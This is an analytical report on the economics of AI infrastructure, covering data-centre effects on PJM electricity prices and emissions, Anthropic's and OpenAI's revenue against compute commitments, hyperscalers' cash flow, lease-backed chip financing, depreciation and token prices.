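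The clearest evidence of higher bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, including northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners offer to have their plants available in a future year. It buys enough capacity for the peak demand it forecasts, so planned data centres can raise the price before anyone builds them. The price for most of the region rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, then to the legal maximum in each of the next two years, $329 and $333.

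A household that adds two kilowatts to peak demand would pay about $20 a month for capacity at $333 per megawatt-day, compared with less than $2 at $29. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated PJM's last three capacity auctions without data centres and attributed about $23 billion, roughly half of the total cost, to data centres. At that share, they would add about $10 a month to this household's bill if its supplier passed on the full cost.

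The estimate depends on what would have happened without data centres. PJM had also been slow to connect new power plants, and it had started to give some gas plants less credit for reliability. Monitoring Analytics itself criticised the auction's design and said small changes in assumptions could move the price a lot. The forecasts may count some projects twice. Still, large new loads in a region short of power plants raised costs for other customers.

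The IEA compared changes in electricity demand with changes in inflation-adjusted electricity prices between 2019 and 2024 across US states, European countries and parts of Asia, and found no clear relationship. US states where demand grew faster generally didn't have larger price rises. Ryan Wiser and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2025.

These comparisons are inconclusive. The IEA's analysis doesn't adjust for fuel costs, taxes or subsidies, and a state average can hide an increase near a cluster of data centres. Data centres may also choose places with cheap electricity, which would make it look as though they keep prices down. Most importantly, the data end in 2024, before customers began to pay PJM's higher capacity prices in June 2025.

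In March 2026, traders in Texas were buying power for delivery through 2030 at fairly steady prices, despite the long queue of data centres. They seemed to expect that new solar, wind and battery projects would keep pace, or that many of the planned data centres would never open. It is easy to blame AI for higher bills that have other causes. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that the war in the Middle East had raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions by disrupting gas supplies.

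The claim that data centres raise household bills is right for PJM's capacity costs but unproven as a general rule. Regulators can influence this. Utilities or regulators in 24 US states have introduced or proposed protections such as deposits, exit fees and minimum payments lasting up to 20 years. From January 2027, Virginia will put very large, steady users in a separate rate class with similar rules. Quebec's utility has proposed charging data centres about twice what other large customers pay.

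The IEA thinks such measures protect utilities better than they protect households. A minimum payment may cover the cost of the line to a data centre but not the data centre's effect on wholesale prices. Few states require data centres to pay all the costs they cause, and Georgia's legislature dropped a proposal to ban utilities from passing those costs on to consumers.

### Emissions and local opposition

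The IEA expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). In April it projected that they would double to 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now and, with a 70% rise, about 300 million in 2030. Electricity use would roughly double by 2030, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 15%, far too little to offset the growth in demand.

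A data centre's sources of electricity depend heavily on its location. The IEA projects that by 2030, natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the US, coal will supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables will supply about 70% for data centres in the European Union.

Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. They also have conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, but the first commercial ones should start only around 2030. A company that buys enough clean power to match its yearly use may still run a data centre on gas or coal power on a windless night. Google and Microsoft aim to match their use with clean power every hour by 2030. The IEA finds that wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of hours at about the same cost as yearly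 matching, while the remaining hours are more expensive.

Local objections can stop a project even when world emissions are a minor issue. The $98 billion of US projects that stalled in the second quarter of 2025 consisted of only 20 developments, so a few local decisions can affect a lot of investment. Developers can't easily avoid objections by building in remote areas, because they still want to be near cities. Of 21 very large US AI data centres that the IEA examined, 19 were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

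Some governments have limited the construction of data centres. Singapore paused new ones in 2019 and later invited applications for a limited amount of new capacity, most recently 200 megawatts. In Canada, Alberta encouraged data centres until developers had requested 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand. Its grid operator then set a temporary limit of 1.2 gigawatts, about 7.5% of the amount requested. Ireland increasingly requires large new users to locate beside new generating capacity. Such rules protect the local grid, but they also favour companies that can afford to build their own power plants.

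## How model developers' revenue compares with their compute bills

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so they pay for chips, buildings and electricity mainly through their bills from cloud companies. Outsiders had to estimate how those bills compared with revenue until October 2026, when Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a US company must file before it sells shares to the public. On 2 November Anthropic added third-quarter results in an amended version. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes that version in detail. No auditor has yet checked the 2026 figures. The shares began trading on 19 November, after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

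### Four results for the same six months

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its prospectus also contains four measures of how the business did, which are listed in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

| Measure | Result | How Anthropic calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | −$0.7 billion | Revenue minus all the costs of running the business |
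| Adjusted operating profit | +$1.6 billion | The same, but ignoring shares given to staff and non-cash charitable gifts |
| Net loss | −$80.7 billion | The operating loss plus changes in the value of its financing and other items |
| Cash flow from operations | +$3.9 billion | Money received minus money paid out in running the business |

Anthropic also had about $8.0 billion of operating costs besides compute, so its total costs were slightly higher than its revenue. The adjusted profit excludes about $2.3 billion of those costs. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it reduces other shareholders' stakes in the company, and a developer that competes for scarce researchers has to keep doing it. The operating loss is therefore a better guide than the adjusted profit to whether the business covers its costs.

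Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can swap the loan for shares worth $1 billion. If the company's value rises fivefold, those shares are worth $5 billion and the company records a loss of $4 billion, although it has paid out no money. The loss was so large because investors came to value the company much more highly. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, puts the company's valuation at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May.

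Revaluing notes and similar financing accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion third-quarter net loss, although *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the loss largely to computing costs.

Cash flow from operations can be higher than profit because some costs use no cash, and because customers may pay early or the company may pay its suppliers late. It also leaves out purchases of equipment. These came to only $482 million in the half-year (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), but Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some dedicated data centres. As it buys more, cash flow from operations will become a less complete measure of its spending.

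### The compute-efficiency ratio

Anthropic divides its revenue by its compute and infrastructure cost and calls the result "compute efficiency". Some entries below are the difference between two published totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Ratio | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | just under 0.7 | – |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.4 | −$1.7 billion |
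| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

A company with a ratio above 1 can still lose money, because the ratio leaves out staff, sales and every other cost besides compute. Given those costs, Anthropic needed a ratio of about 1.9 to break even in the second quarter and 1.78 in the third. The ratio also differs from a gross margin because it counts the compute used to develop future models as well as the compute used to serve customers. A developer could therefore raise its ratio quickly by cutting research, but could end up with a worse model a year later.

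The ratio fell in the third quarter mainly because Anthropic ran short of capacity. It bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half the quarter's total, under short-term contracts that cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. Anthropic hasn't published the price difference, but if short-term compute cost 50% more, buying it under multi-year contracts would have saved about $1.7 billion and raised the ratio to 2.07, almost exactly the second-quarter level.

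Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. That is slightly more than the quarter's operating loss, though some customers presumably used more because prices were lower. Costs also included $2.0 billion, apparently a one-off, to match employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion.

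### Research and inference

The prospectus is less clear about how much compute goes to research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and that compute for research cost $9.7 billion. Together these exceed the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on all compute, so the $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay and other research costs.

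If the whole $2.4 billion was compute, inference for customers made up about 27% of the compute bill. The other 73%, or $6.5 billion, went to research and anything Anthropic accounts for elsewhere, possibly including free use of its products. This split is much more weighted towards research than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025, in which development and inference were about equal.

Based on the same figures, selling model output appears to have become very profitable. The cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year while revenue rose about fourteenfold, so that cost fell from almost 90 cents per dollar of revenue to about 15 cents. Some of the drop may come from how Anthropic classifies its costs, but a change this large probably reflects a real fall in the cost of inference relative to its price.

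### What Anthropic has promised to pay

To avoid expensive short-term compute, Anthropic has signed contracts that run for years. Many are non-cancellable, so it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. For example, if it uses less of Google's cloud than agreed, it has to pay Google the difference, according to the draft prospectus described in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

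Press reports of the total differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post, itemises one of the larger totals, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a rounded figure for the October filing.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing only, as a minimum |
| $518 billion | Dina | Compute contracts in a September draft, mostly non-cancellable |
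| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases, 70% of it non-cancellable |
| up to $750 billion | Parekh | Cloud contracts and chip leases, with up to $150 billion still in negotiation |
| about $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments in the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases in the November amendment |

The $895.4 billion is the most complete figure. It includes short-term contracts, leases that haven't started and deals signed after the end of September, and nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. The totals differ partly because they are from different dates and Anthropic kept signing deals. Its commitment to Google's cloud grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the October filing and the amendment.

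*Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions such as partners obtaining finance, or can be terminated before the arrangement takes effect. That leaves $681.6 billion, but even a contract in force can commit a company to less than its total value. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus for a deal in which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to less than $4 billion at any time.

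The payments are also spread over almost twenty years. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months to September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year, nearly three times what Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

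At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to about 1.5% of its spending commitments. Usage fees make up 79% of its revenue, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

### If revenue grows more slowly than the contracts assume

A simple calculation shows how much growth Anthropic needs. Suppose revenue starts from the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. Other costs take 27% of revenue, as they did that quarter if one ignores share-based pay and the donation charge. Anthropic meets its existing commitments on schedule but buys no further compute. Then, from October 2026 to the end of 2030:

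surplus = 0.73 × total revenue − $447.5 billion

| Revenue growth per year | Total revenue | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $288 billion | −$237 billion |
| 15% | $424 billion | −$138 billion |
| 30% | $608 billion | −$3 billion |
| 60% | $1,182 billion | +$415 billion |

Anthropic would break even over the period if its revenue grew 30% a year, which is less than it grew in the third quarter alone. At that rate it would still need cash in the second year, when its payments rise and it would fall about $33 billion short.

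Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including unused credit. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company itself planned to sell 97% of the shares on offer, so the listing should have added almost $80 billion before fees. This money would comfortably cover the shortfall at 15% growth. With no growth, Anthropic would run out of money shortly before the end of 2030 and still owe about $448 billion.

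A gradual slowdown therefore looks survivable on these assumptions, but a sudden loss of customers would be worse. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15% in the third quarter, so losing 15% of revenue without cutting any costs would eliminate the adjusted profit. There was no sign of such a loss across the business as a whole. By Anthropic's measure of net revenue retention, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

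The most doubtful assumption is that Anthropic buys no more compute. Its compute spending was $433 million in 2023 and has since grown about fourfold a year, compared with about threefold for OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). If Anthropic's trend continued, it would spend about $100 billion in the year to September 2027, well above the $69.8 billion it has committed to. It would then need about $140 billion in revenue that year to cover its costs, twice the third-quarter pace, so keeping up with competitors may be harder than paying for the contracts already signed.

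Anthropic's revenue must grow faster to satisfy shareholders than to pay suppliers. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated before the filing that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, which implies growth of roughly 50% to 60% a year. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the market briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Growth of 30% a year would be enough to pay the suppliers but too slow to justify that price.

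### OpenAI's accounts

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned. The net loss was $60.4 billion, almost $40 billion more than the operating loss. Capefearadvisors attributes the difference to the same kind of revaluation that inflated Anthropic's net loss.

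Close to half of OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute and one of its investors. About 9% of its revenue came from Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, so OpenAI's revenue was not mainly its investors' own money returning to it.

The newest figures for OpenAI are estimates and plans, not financial accounts. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its run rate, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending.

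By a rough comparison, OpenAI earned about 78 cents in revenue per dollar spent on compute in 2025, more than Anthropic's 62 cents. If OpenAI's revenue also triples in 2026, it will earn about $39 billion, still 78 cents per dollar of compute. Anthropic earned $1.77 per dollar of compute in the first nine months of 2026.

OpenAI's revenue has tripled, but its compute bill has too, so its financial position hasn't improved. It would need about $11 billion from investors in 2026 to pay for compute alone. Raising money may also be getting harder. 吕 cites market reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

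### Chinese developers

China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The two American companies' run rates were about $40 billion and $65 billion in mid-2026, so a tenth would be roughly $10 billion a year, or less than $2 billion per firm on average. Anthropic spent almost as much on compute in a single quarter.

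The Chinese firms earn money directly from consumer apps, paid access to models, licences, and systems for businesses and governments, and indirectly from cloud computing and advertising. The indirect income makes the comparison less exact, because a company can give its model away to rent out the servers that run it, and there is no accounting rule for how much of that rental income to attribute to the model.

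Smaller developers spend far less in total, but most of their spending also goes to compute. awesomecapital (2026), a blog, reproduces Epoch AI estimates that compute took between 57% and 70% of total spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025. At Z.ai, research compute alone took 58% of spending in the first half of that year.

These firms matter to American developers despite their low revenue. Moonshot AI, for example, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. American companies such as Fireworks sell access to it, which gives customers an alternative to Claude and puts pressure on Anthropic's prices.

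### Investment or running cost?

Defenders of the industry treat research compute as an investment, as in the payback model, while critics call it a running cost because developers can't stop training models. Companies account for it as a running cost, deducting it from the current period's revenue. Even with this cost deducted, Anthropic came close to breaking even in 2026.

Anthropic's spending in 2025 also seems to have paid off quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $9.7 billion that year, including $6.8 billion on compute, though the later filing implies about $7.4 billion for compute. In the first half of 2026, revenue exceeded the reported cost of serving customers by $13.9 billion. If half of all compute had gone to inference, the difference would still be $11.8 billion. Some of that revenue came from models finished in 2026, but the 2025 spending still does not appear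 to have been wasted.

Evidence that customers follow the best model supports the critics. Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period when its models were less competitive. Anthropic's revenue still grew 47%, so falling behind for a few months slowed its growth but didn't reverse it.

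Scott Bickley, an adviser whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, argued that developers need some combination of higher prices, lower serving costs and a longer useful life for their capital. Anthropic has cut its serving costs sharply relative to revenue, but it is also cutting prices, and frequent releases shorten the time each model has to bring in revenue.

Some research probably only keeps a developer level with its rivals, and some expands the business. Nobody knows the proportions, but they don't matter much to a comparison of the two companies. If half of the $6.5 billion that Anthropic spent on compute for purposes other than serving customers is treated as investment and excluded, its first-half operating loss of $0.7 billion becomes a profit of about $2.6 billion. OpenAI's research compute came to about $9 billion in 2025. Excluding half of that would reduce its operating loss from $20.9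 billion to $16.4 billion, and excluding all of it would still leave a loss of about $12 billion. OpenAI's whole loss would count as investment only if researchers' pay and much of the cost of serving and attracting users were included too.

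## Who finances the data centres and on what terms

Other companies buy the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. A few very rich technology companies used to pay for it with cash from their own operations. Their spending now exceeds that cash, and more of the money comes from lenders, new shareholders and leasing deals that chip suppliers help to guarantee.

### Spending passes cash flow

The largest technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital expenditures in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise another 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Five of these companies together now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production.

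The forecast looks about right. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion only because other firms delivered capacity late.

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capital expenditure with operating cash flow at these four companies and Oracle. Since mid-2023, capital expenditure had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and it did. The table gives free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. The Oracle figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) and the others from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*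 (王, 2026), a Yicai article.

| Company | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | When Epoch AI's trends crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | −$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
| Oracle (June to August) | −$5.4 billion | before mid-2026 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Q3 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Q3 2028 |
| All five | −$31.5 billion | Q3 2026 |

One quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change. Amazon's deficit was larger than the companies' combined deficit, and it collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter. Alphabet's shortfall includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine. But longer periods also show deficits. Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over twelve months, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier. In *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, Ehsan (2026) puts the five companies' spending at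 $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and their operating cash flow at $542.9 billion. Spending had never before exceeded operating cash flow in the data, which go back to 2011.

S&P Global Ratings, which 王 cites, expects these five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

### How the companies cover the gap

The companies began by spending less on buying back their own shares. Ehsan reports that the five spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. That saved $68 billion, far more than the $14 billion deficit, but buybacks are now too small for another cut of that size.

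They have also raised outside capital. In the third quarter Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt. In October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first US dollar issue since 2017, although its operations still covered its spending. Most of the five have large cash reserves, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Oracle, the exception, has $125 billion of debt and a lower credit rating than its main competitors, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). Some of its customers now pay in advance or bring their own chips.

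Free cash flow understates how much the hyperscalers have promised to spend, because a company that leases a data centre commits itself to years of payments but spends little cash when it signs. Meta, for example, is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. PIMCO, a large bond investor, counts $822 billion of future lease commitments that the hyperscalers have not yet had to put on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion in February 2026.

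### Borrowing against a developer's lease

A developer without a hyperscaler's cash can still get others to buy equipment for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows one such arrangement, which supplies Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose company that exists only for this deal, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors. Funds managed by Apollo lead the group, which includes Blackstone and several global banks.
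3. The special-purpose company buys the racks of TPUs as they become available and leases them to Anthropic. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages, so that the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits when Google deploys more TPUs, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers most of what the senior lenders are still owed.

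The senior lenders provide $30 billion and have first claim on any money. The junior lenders provide $4.5 billion, come second and have no guarantee from Broadcom, whose own liability has a reported limit of $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic defaulted when the special-purpose company owed the full $34.5 billion:

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
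| $32 billion | 0 | 0 | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 0 | $4.5 billion |
| 0 | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The junior lenders would lose everything if the racks sold for 13% less than the debt. Each lease payment reduces the debt, but the racks also lose value, so the lenders' risk depends on which falls faster. If Anthropic stopped paying, resale prices would probably be low, because the cause would likely hurt other buyers of AI chips too.

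The buildings are financed separately. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf.

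The Lake Mariner lease runs for ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's first TPU lease. Fluidstack will therefore owe rent on the building for years after the TPU lease ends, even if no one wants to install new chips there.

### What the interest rates say about the risk

Most of the senior debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, and the junior debt pays 8.5%. The extra 2.75 percentage points give a rough idea of how much risk lenders see. A lender who cared only about the average return would find the two equally attractive if the junior debt had an additional chance p of losing everything each year, where:

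(1 − p) × 1.085 = 1.0575

This gives p of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. The figure suggests that lenders considered Anthropic's failure unlikely but still worth charging for. It isn't a forecast of default, because lenders also want to be paid for bearing risk and might recover part of their money.

Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, equal to $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt. It is an upper limit because the senior lenders are also repaid first. If they would have accepted 7% for being repaid first without a guarantee, for example, the guarantee would be worth 1.25 points, or $300 million a year. The deal includes no senior debt without a guarantee, so the true value is unknown.

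The $3.2 billion Lake Mariner loan carries 7.75% interest, even though Google supports it and buildings normally outlast chips. Epoch AI suggests that lenders worry about construction delays and the limits of Google's guarantee. The guarantee covers rent, so it gives lenders little protection until the building is finished.

### Three years or six

*Depreciation* lets companies report healthy profits while they run out of cash. They spread the price of a chip over the years they expect to use it instead of deducting it all from profit when they buy it. For example, a company might buy $12 billion of chips that bring in $3.5 billion a year after running costs.

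| | Written off over 3 years | Written off over 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly profit in years 1 to 3 | −$0.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Six-year profit if the chips keep earning | +$9 billion | +$9 billion |
| Six-year profit if they earn nothing after year 3 | −$1.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |

The depreciation schedule affects when the company reports profit, but not its total profit. If the chips stop earning after three years, the company on the six-year schedule will have reported $4.5 billion of profit and must then write off the remaining $6 billion at once.

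Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. It bought up to $33 billion of them in the third quarter of 2026. Spread over six years, that adds about $5.6 billion a year to its costs, compared with $11 billion a year if the useful life were three years.

Oracle has the best evidence that GPUs have long useful lives. Its chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said in September 2026 that the company had renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired that quarter, at prices 20% higher than before. Most of those chips were at least four years old, according to 龙's report on Oracle's call with analysts, *甲骨文电话会*. But Dubach argues in *AI Capex Arms Race* that the cost of inference is falling so fast that existing chips may become uneconomic well before their owners have written them off.

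Part of the fall in cost comes from better software, which old chips can also run, and this weakens Dubach's argument. If a new method lets a chip produce ten times as many tokens and each sells for a tenth of the price, the chip earns as much as before. Better chips are a bigger threat to old chips' earnings, especially at a site without enough spare power to run both.

Oracle's evidence comes from a period of shortage, though, and the company benefits if investors believe that chips last a long time. Its oldest chips also date from a time when the industry bought far fewer chips. Vanguard, an investment company, puts hyperscalers' capital expenditure at $159 billion in 2022 and $777 billion in 2026. When chips bought in 2026 are four years old, they will compete with many more new chips than Oracle's oldest chips did at that age. A six-year life is believable if demand keeps outrunning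 supply, but nobody has tested it in a glut.

Depreciation will reduce profits even if the six-year lifespan is right. In Vanguard's figures, analysts expect spending to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If companies wrote off all of it over six years, the yearly charge would rise from about $310 billion in 2026 to $970 billion in 2030. The real increase should be smaller, since about a third of the money is spent on buildings, which last longer, but the charge would keep rising for years after spending levelled off.

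### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Critics worry that some demand for AI hardware is circular. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on chips that cost $5 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $5 billion of profit, and owns a stake in a growing company, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the stake is worthless and the chip maker has lost the $5 billion it spent making the chips and a major customer.

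Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion, including a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Most of that quarter's profit therefore came from a rise in the estimated value of a customer. Such gains can reverse. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter.

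Circular financing, where suppliers fund the developer that pays them, is less of a concern if the developer's revenue from customers covers its compute bill. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was well above its compute bill, so it didn't need its suppliers' money to pay them. OpenAI's revenue fell short of its compute bill in 2025, so the concern applies more to OpenAI.

Guarantees such as Broadcom's avoid circular financing, because outside lenders pay for the chips, but they may be weaker when they are needed. Broadcom would have to pay if a major AI developer failed, which is also when its own chip sales would probably be falling. Google has a similar problem, because it supports Fluidstack's rent and also sells computing to Anthropic.

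### Whether money is the limit

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the $50 billion building programme that these loans support. Lenders arranged much of the money before its revenue rose sharply, and some accepted the junior debt with no guarantee.

This is good evidence that a fast-growing developer can borrow several times its revenue, but it is less clear that the method can grow much further. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. At the same debt per gigawatt, the chips alone would require close to $700 billion in debt, and Broadcom's guarantees could total about $580 billion before any repayments. Lenders would have to decide whether Broadcom could honour guarantees of that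 size during a slump in its own market.

The IEA warns that data-centre investment has become too large for companies to fund from their balance sheets alone, so the pace of construction now depends on market sentiment. The warning is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, since lenders who are generous today can become less so next year.

Investors had become more selective by October 2026. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after it reported negative cash flow, while Oracle's rose nearly 11% when it said it would cap its outside financing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cash is king as investors draw new battle lines in AI spending* (2026). Disappointing growth in search revenue also contributed to Alphabet's fall. Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan, whom Ehsan quotes, thinks investors still care much more about earnings per share than about free cash flow. If he is right, they may lose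 patience only when depreciation starts to cut into profits.

The companies haven't slowed their spending so far, and Amazon, Alphabet and others expect to spend more in 2027. Analysts now expect spending to level off after that, but they have been too cautious before. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. If spending did level off, developers could not keep multiplying their computing budgets three- or fourfold every year. They would have to rely more on cheaper computing or take capacity from other users.

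### Who would lose money in a downturn

If the chips earned less than planned, the hyperscalers' shareholders would probably bear the largest losses. Operating cash flow equalled about 97% of the five companies' capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026, so the companies, not lenders, own most of the equipment and would have to write some of it off. They also couldn't stop spending at once. Alphabet alone has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, equal to more than four years of capital expenditure at its 2026 rate.

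Most of these companies could survive that, but Oracle is more vulnerable. It has $664 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about half of which should arrive within three years. That income depends on its customers' ability to pay, and Oracle must repay its own debts even if they can't.

A developer in financial trouble would owe money on its long contracts, and its shareholders could lose everything. The losses would then reach the owners and lenders behind its data centres. In Anthropic's TPU deal, the junior lenders would take losses first, followed by Broadcom under its guarantee. The senior lenders would lose money only if the guarantee ran out or Broadcom failed to pay. TeraWulf has agreed to fund the completion of Lake Mariner, so it bears the risk of construction costs before Google's support begins. Many of the lenders are banks and insurers, so large enough losses could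 spread beyond the technology industry.

How much a lender recovered would depend on the contract as well as the borrower. PIMCO stresses the order in which creditors are repaid, the length of the loan and the covenants, which restrict what a borrower may do. Two funds that lent for AI infrastructure could have very different results if one had a claim on a finished data centre with grid power and the other had a junior claim on ageing chips.

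Most of the data centres would remain usable even if their owners lost money on them. A buyer who paid half of what a bankrupt site cost to build could rent out its chips cheaply and still make money. Businesses and universities that use AI would benefit, but the surviving owners, who had paid full price, would have to compete with the lower rents.

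## Prices and shortages facing those who deploy models

Organisations that deploy AI have yet to benefit from any glut of chips. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of a token fell in 2026 while accelerator rental prices rose. Many customers still paid more because they used far more tokens.

### Buying tokens, renting chips or owning them

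Deployers who buy tokens, from a model's developer or from a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model, pay nothing when nobody is using the model, while those who run an open-weight model on a rented server pay the same whether the server is busy or idle.

*Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (Noren, 2026) relays an average price from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post by the makers of a weekly price index, puts the price of open models 81% below that of closed ones. At that discount, a hosted open model would cost about $0.48 per million tokens if a closed model cost $2.50.

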